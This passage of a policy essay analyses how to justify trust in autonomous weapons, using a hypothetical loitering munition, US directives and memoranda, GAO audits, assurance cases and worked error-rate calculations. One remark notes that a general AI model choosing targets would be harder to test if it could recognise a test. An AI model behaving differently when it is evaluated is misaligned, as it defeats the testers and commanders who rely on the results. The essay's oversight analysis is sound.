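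Company B from the earlier example, which could not say where its training pictures came from, would struggle to meet these requirements. Company A, which had logged its pictures, could probably meet them, even though nobody can follow its network's arithmetic. Whether it does depends on what "explainable" means, which the directive doesn't define. On a strict reading, hardly any large neural network would qualify. But the directive requires only what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences, so officials could accept a good account of the data, the development process and the test results.

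The armed services must train operators and commanders in a weapon's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions, including how enemy action might affect it. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such controls could have helped in the second Patriot shootdown, when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" and one of them fired automatically.

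### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Before the second approval, the officials must check that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that operators can readily understand the controls, and that someone will monitor for changes that could cause failures. A legal review must also be complete by then.

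Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review if they target only objects and the attack they face is sudden or overwhelming. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. The loitering munition is not, because its operator chooses only a type of target, and under the directive a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group".

Suppose the manufacturer sells a second munition with the same camera, network and warhead, intended only for use against a particular tank formation that an operator has selected. The Pentagon could class it as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from review by the three senior officials, though the directive's testing rules would still apply. The exemption makes sense if the tanks are alone in a desert and the munition arrives within minutes. But if the tanks have moved to a farm before it arrives,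 the munition has to tell them from tractors using the same opaque software as the first.

A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, tasks, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver power doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

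Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the review required by the 2012 version of the directive (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed the review, or the Pentagon kept the results secret.

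Independent scrutiny of testing is also limited. As of February 2026, the operational test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track purchasing route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The figure isn't specific to autonomous weapons. The directive requires the same testing on every route, but without the test office's oversight, the service that wants the weapon may be the main judge of the results.

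### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, NSPM-11, calls for all AI in this field to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines both reliability and robustness in terms of performance, so an army would show them mainly through a track record.

Steerability means that people can change how a system behaves internally so that it pursues the goals they set. This requires access to the system's design, or at least some way to change it, but little understanding of how it works. For example, engineers can retrain a network to avoid tractors without knowing how its calculations have changed.

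Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and correct it when necessary. Nobody can do this for a munition in flight if it has no radio link. The army could still record what its munitions hit and correct the next version, which might satisfy the definition but would not protect anyone from a munition already in flight. The memorandum doesn't specify whether people must be able to intervene in each attack.

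The memorandum doesn't mention explainability or traceability, but it ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to have been announced publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide. An update could keep the directive's demands for design knowledge, since they don't conflict with the memorandum.

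Some of the new rules may remain secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex and for standard AI testing methods that agencies would publish only "where appropriate". Officials had until 3 October to submit the methods for review. These methods could help testers apply the directive's standard of "sufficient confidence" consistently.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to allow every lawful military use of its technology. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He did not reject the weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

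The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside the C4ISRNET article *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

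The two sides argued mainly about who should decide. Amodei gave no failure rate in his statement, and the Pentagon didn't claim in its reply that the models were reliable enough. His claim was also about large general models, so we can infer little from it about the munition's network, which has one narrow task that testers can check directly. A general model that chose targets would be much harder to test, especially if it could recognise a test.

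A supplier's doubts about its own product are worth taking seriously, because the supplier often knows more about it than the buyer. But the whole weapon still needs testing, and a judgement made in February may not hold for later models. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that could not reliably identify its targets in realistic tests ought to fail the senior review. If that review was strict and nobody waived it, Anthropic would not have needed an exception of its own.

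Official policy has since favoured the Pentagon's side. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a department strategy from January had already called for "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". NSPM-11 requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also order contracts ended with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can make exceptions for up to a year.

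These provisions require neither knowledge of a system's design nor a track record. But one of them helps keep a track record useful by barring companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier could secretly replace a model, the army's test results might apply to software it no longer had.

### Rules for moving faster

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine but did not make it public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide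 them.

The reported passages set no standard of reliability and require neither kind of evidence. A Pentagon official who was asked about them said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be true now, but the passages are about what American forces might do later.

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones has more immediate effects. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists several changes:

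- Approvers must use existing test results and other documents from another service or agency to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information.
- Approvers will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

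The memorandum relies on track records, including those compiled by other people. Reusing them saves money and avoids delays during which soldiers may die. But a system that stops drones over an empty desert may later face the same drones beside a busy airport, where there are civilian aircraft and many more radio signals. The desert results would not show how often the system mistakes a civilian aircraft for a drone.

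Ten days may be enough for lawyers to read test results, but it leaves little time to order new tests if they find a gap. Lawyers could delay the start of the 10 days by saying that they have not yet received the required information. But officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation, and the memorandum requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

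The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also faces pressure for speed. An internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Directive 3000.09 covers every part of the department, so the new command would have to follow it too.

### Records of models and data

A software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires design knowledge. Developers who use AI must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety.

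It's less clear whether the instruction covers the pictures used to train a weapon. Its rule on records mainly covers AI that helps programmers write code. If a programmer asked a chatbot to write the munition's navigation software, the record would have to name the chatbot. The munition's own network learned from pictures of tanks and tractors, and a supplier might argue that the pictures trained the network rather than "generated" software. On that reading, company B could keep the required records and still not know where its pictures came from. The ethical principle on data sources in Directive 3000.09 would close this gap for weapons, if officials enforced it.

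The instruction covers national security systems and requires lists of the components in custom software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. It also requires contracts to give the department enough rights over software and data to maintain and modify its systems. Without such rights, an army that found a fault in its munition might have to rely on the manufacturer to investigate and fix it.

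### Do projects follow the rules?

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. It reports that the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February.

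KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by NPR, gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

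The first result isn't necessarily bad, since finding risks is one purpose of testing. A team that found none might have built an excellent system or might not have looked hard enough. The other two are more worrying, though some projects were at an early stage and most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. The GAO selected the projects rather than drawing them at random, so we can't infer from the counts how common these problems are among the other 368 uses.

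Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. But they have more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. The GAO says that plan further defines the tenets, so a target-recognition project for a weapon could breach the directive by ignoring them, though an office chatbot would not.

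The department has few people to help projects apply the principles. The division responsible had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says the department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

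### Britain and Japan

Britain's main rules on military AI, published in 2024 as JSP 936, cover all defence uses of AI, not just weapons. They put into practice five ethical principles that the defence ministry adopted in 2022, including understanding and reliability. The reliability principle requires a demonstrated record and regular checks as systems change or enter new surroundings.

The principle of understanding deals with opacity more directly than the American directive does. It allows for learned software that is hard to explain fully, but requires that people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those accountable for it. An inspector could meet this part of the principle by examining what the munition attacked in a large set of trials, without tracing the network's calculations. But if the trials included no harvesters, an audit of the outputs alone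 would not show how the munition responds to them.

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. They divide projects by risk, and higher-risk projects go through a legal and policy review as well as a technical one. Japan has said it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, so no evidence about such a weapon's design or track record would lead to approval. The loitering munition could be eligible for approval in the United States if it did well enough in tests, but in Japan its developers would probably have to redesign it so that a person approved each attack.

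## Who needs to know what, and which rules follow?

Nobody has to know everything about a weapon if the people who know different parts of it pass on what others need to know. Engineers know how they built and trained the loitering munition, testers know how it has performed, and operators have a sense of how it behaves from using it. The commander takes much of this on their word, as airline passengers rely on experts. This trust is justified if these people could have found the weapon's faults and would have reported them, and if their warnings reach the commander intact.

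### When to take someone's word

Suppose an independent tester passes 95 per cent of good weapons and 10 per cent of bad ones. If the commander thought before the test that a weapon was equally likely to be good or bad, a pass makes it about 90 per cent likely to be good. If pressure leads the tester to pass half of the bad weapons, a pass makes it only about 66 per cent likely to be good. The test report may look identical in both cases, so the commander needs to know who wrote it and what would have happened to them if they had failed the weapon.

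The Pentagon's independent test office can now do less of this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by more than half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that he argued the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They told GAO that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Commanders would not know to allow for those shortfalls. The staff also feared that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. Both concerns are the staff's predictions, not a count of faulty weapons.

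Pressure to field weapons quickly can also affect testers who keep their jobs. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech that month, he said the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Although delay can lead to soldiers' deaths, testers who expect their superiors to see them as an obstacle have a reason not to ask for another fifty launches.

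Secrecy creates a different problem, because even an honest tester can't report what the manufacturer withholds. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing models and deciding when to retrain them, though supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. Real projects may do better than the instructions require, but if a project office forgets to require access to training data in the contract, the manufacturer may later be able to refuse it.

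Warnings also get lost on the way. Suppose an engineer's warning about harvesters has to pass through a tester, the author of the manual and an instructor before it reaches the operator. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of these four handovers, about a third of such warnings never arrive:

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives a real example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994 American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was in contact with the F-15s, didn't know this.

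A partial remedy is to report the test result with its limits. "95 per cent" can be passed up the chain of command without its context, but "95 per cent, open desert, daylight, version 1" is harder to misuse. Commanders should also be able to question the testers directly.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case combines what these people know into an argument that others can check. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A case for the munition might contain:

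- **Claim:** In open desert by day, version 1 of the software attacks a civilian vehicle in at most one search in 100.
- **Evidence:** The results of the munition's encounters with civilian vehicles on a desert range.
- **Argument:** Reasons to think that the range resembles the desert where the army will fight, and that the munitions in service run the version that the testers examined.

People easily overlook the argument because the claim and the evidence look complete without it. Richard and colleagues call it the weak link for AI agents in military command. These agents choose their own sources and retain information from earlier work, so the agent in use may differ from the one that was tested. The study excludes simpler machine learning like the munition's, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever the munition's software or surroundings change.

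The case also has to suit its reader. As Tate points out, the explanation that best helps an operator decide when to rely on a system will usually differ from the one an approving official needs.

### How to attack one

Engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a defeater. For example, a reviewer might object that the vehicles on the test range were clean, whereas vehicles in war are covered in dust. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team behind the case can show that dust makes no difference, change the weapon or the argument, or openly accept the doubt. The case is incomplete until the team has responded to every defeater in one of these ways.

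*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team dismissed a doubt and what the team assumed. If the team dismissed a doubt about dust because the army planned to fight in the wet season, someone can reopen the question when the weather changes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also proposes countercases, in which people argue for the opposite conclusion to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Neither practice helps with a fault that no reviewer thinks of.

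The safety case for the British Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, shows how badly the process can go wrong. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how the safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, was produced. The ministry had outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years. Nobody at the aircraft's home base took part, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". About 40 per cent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft in 2006.

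The Nimrod's good track record made things worse. The inquiry's report found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). By then the aircraft were old and the air force was using them more heavily, so part of that record came from when they were newer and used less heavily.

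Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He would rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the armed forces write them with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Writing them is harder for learned software, because the manufacturer may be the only one who knows how it was trained. An army that wants to write its own case therefore needs a contractual right to the training records.

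### Certifying weapons instead of controlling each use

Cummings argues that "meaningful human control" of every attack is an illusion. People who must approve or abort a strike within seconds, under stress and with too much information, often get it wrong. A pilot can also follow every instruction and still hit the wrong building. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had supplied the wrong coordinates and a review had missed the error.

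She would replace this demand with certification at two levels. Senior decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed services would have to prove through testing that the weapon can identify the target, respond to events and follow the rules of engagement better than people could in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

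In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought machine-learned vision fell far short, partly because it could fail to recognise an ordinary vehicle in an unusual position, such as a school bus on its side. She also thought engineers didn't know how to test such software for errors. Her standard would therefore have kept the loitering munition out of service then. An army that wanted to use it today would have to show that these problems no longer applied.

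Her more recent work still emphasizes testing but adds a moratorium. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, would keep generative AI, such as the models behind chatbots, out of weapon control until people can predict its hallucinations, or plausible but false outputs. For AI-enabled weapons in general, Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, prefers strict testing to an outright ban. She wants physical test ranges because experience with self-driving cars has shown that simulation alone can miss hidden faults.

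Her proposal is right about the last few seconds, since an abort button is of little use to an operator who has no time to press it. Certification can replace some supervision of the weapon in flight, but somebody still has to check before each launch that the certified conditions hold, because refugees may have entered the search area that morning. The proposal also suits a Tomahawk better than the munition, because no senior officer could certify the munition's individual targets in advance.

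### Trust as a contract

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to record the decisions people make before launch. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for the time when the weapon acts without human intervention, much as a patient can sign an advance care directive stating what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Trusting the weapon would then mean believing that it will stay within the limits people set in advance in an explicit contract.

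The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather, the authorised missions, and the risks that the commander accepts. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's and require records for a later inquiry. Commanders who sign it would need to know the weapon intimately from trials and simulations, while senior officers would need only a summary of its main decision points.

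Devitt thinks commanders can't be fully responsible for a decision if someone gave them only part of the relevant information, just as misleading information undermines a patient's consent. This usefully adds to the idea of divided knowledge, because it makes withholding a warning a breach of duty. But commanders who knew something was missing and chose not to ask should share the blame.

A munition can't make a promise, so the obligations must fall on its developers and the army. Devitt says an autonomous system won't be able to deviate from its authorised actions. That is plausible for "stay inside this area", if the navigation works, but much less plausible for "attack only tanks". A munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank has broken the contract, but its software doesn't register a breach. In a similar example from Devitt, a sensor classifies cardboard cut-outs as a truck with 95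 per cent confidence.

She also acknowledges that advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely goes as planned. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions. The Red Cross would still object, since it wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and deactivate them. The civilians in the search area also haven't agreed to any directive.

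### Six candidate rules

| Rule | Main cost | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a weapon only for stated conditions of use | Troops may have a weapon that they can't use when the fighting moves | Commanders who want discretion |
| Require more evidence where errors could do more harm | Many more trials for populated areas | Officials who consider delay the greater danger |
| Retest after a material change | Corrections reach troops later | Forces whose enemies keep changing their methods |
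| Keep records of training data and versions | Higher prices, and fewer suppliers | Companies that guard trade secrets |
| Qualify operators on the actual system | Training time and expended munitions | Armies that are expanding quickly |
| Monitor weapons in service, with grounds for withdrawal | Extra drones or radio links, which an enemy may detect | Units that could lose a weapon in the middle of a campaign |

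The first three rules follow from every position on trust. A weapon's record is evidence only about similar conditions and software, so people who rely on records need limits and retests. Wood's handlers need them because they develop their feel for a weapon in particular places and with a particular version. Roff and Danks want soldiers to understand weapons in a way that carries over to new conditions, but say soldiers don't yet. Philosophers who think people can rely on machines but not trust them should accept the same rules, because relying on an untested weapon is as dangerous as trusting one.

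If a munition were approved only for stated conditions, a commander whose manual doesn't mention farmland would not be allowed to use the munition there.

The second rule follows from the definition of justified trust, which requires stronger evidence when an error would do more harm. Critics of the rule can object that withholding a weapon also does harm, which is a reason to count both harms. That may justify approving a weapon sooner for use in empty desert, but it doesn't make a small test better evidence of how the weapon would perform in towns.

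A rule that requires retesting after material changes must define "material", or armies will either test every trivial change or none. A reasonable test is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and treat the change as material if they would attack different vehicles. Troops could keep using the old version in its approved conditions while the new one is retested.

Monitoring also follows from every position, because enemies adapt and nobody can test everything in advance. Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision and want evidence to have expiry conditions. An army might suspend the munition if 100 launches produced four or more attacks on civilian vehicles. If the true rate were still the permitted one in 100, the chance of suspension would be about 2 per cent. If the rate had risen to one in 20, the chance would be about 74 per cent, but it would fall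 to about 24 per cent if monitors noticed only half of the wrongful attacks. An army that can't see what its munitions hit therefore can't rely on such a rule. Even one unexplained attack on a bus should at least prompt an investigation, because waiting for four means accepting three more.

Records of training data are more controversial. Someone who cares only about performance needs to know which version of the weapon the results came from, but not which images it was trained on. Durán would want the training data records because development practices are part of the evidence, and Wood would want them because handlers need to know what the weapon learned from. Durán and Wood have the better argument while testing is limited, because hidden tampering can leave a weapon's test results unchanged.

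Everyone supports operator qualification at least in part. If trained crews produced the test results, even someone who relies only on records should want similarly trained crews in the field. Wood, Roff and Danks would go further and require experience with the weapon itself. That experience would have to include some real launches, so that crews learn where the simulator is wrong.

People who think it is always wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill would reject the whole list on the grounds that it permits something that should be illegal. But someone can hold that view and still want these rules while states refuse a ban.

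### From the desert to the town

Suppose the army has approved version 1 of the munition for daytime use in open desert. It then installs version 2, which recognises tanks under netting, just as the fighting moves to a town. A commander wants to use version 2 there the next morning.

Under the first and third rules, the approval covers neither the town nor the new software. Testers can begin by running both versions on recordings from both places. Suppose these are the numbers of wrongful attacks for every 1,000 civilian vehicles:

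| Software | Desert recordings | Town recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Version 2 | 1 | 14 |

The update did not change the rate of this error in the desert but more than doubled it in the town. Engineers who tested only version 2 in the town could not have separated the two causes. If each search there passed 200 civilian vehicles, and the munition found no tank first, version 2 would attack one of them about 94 per cent of the time. Going back to version 1 would reduce this only to about 70 per cent, so the commander should not launch either version there.

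The second rule can be used to calculate how much evidence an approval would take. Suppose the army accepts a wrongful attack in one search in 100, and a desert search passes one civilian vehicle every two flights on average. The software may then attack at most one in 50 of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 149 encounters without an attack. With 200 civilian vehicles in the town, the limit is one in 20,000, and showing that takes about 60,000 such encounters. Testers needn't destroy a munition each time, because an ordinary aircraft can carry its camera and software past the vehicles, but finding 60,000 independent encounters would still be very difficult.

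The army could instead ask for approval on one road outside the town, where reconnaissance shows no more than five civilian vehicles. It would then need an error rate of no more than one in 500, which would take about 1,500 encounters without an error to show. Both versions fail this standard on the town recordings, so the developers would have to retrain the software first. They might find from their records that few of the training pictures came from streets, and would then know to photograph more streets.

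Crews would then have to requalify, since version 3 might break off attacks in situations where version 1 did not. The army would also have to keep another drone overhead to see what each munition hit. A strike on a correctly identified tank might still be unlawful, because it could kill people in a house beside the road. Until all this was done, the commander could have a person approve each attack, use another weapon, or wait. If the tanks were shelling the town, civilians could also die while the commander waited.

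The positions on trust would differ only at the end. Suppose version 3 passes its 1,500 encounters, but the company refuses to reveal where it got the new pictures. An official who cares only about performance could approve it for the road, while Durán would have reason to insist on seeing the records. Wood would want handlers who had worked with version 3, and Roff and Danks would want the whole unit to have trained with it before anyone launched it near the town.
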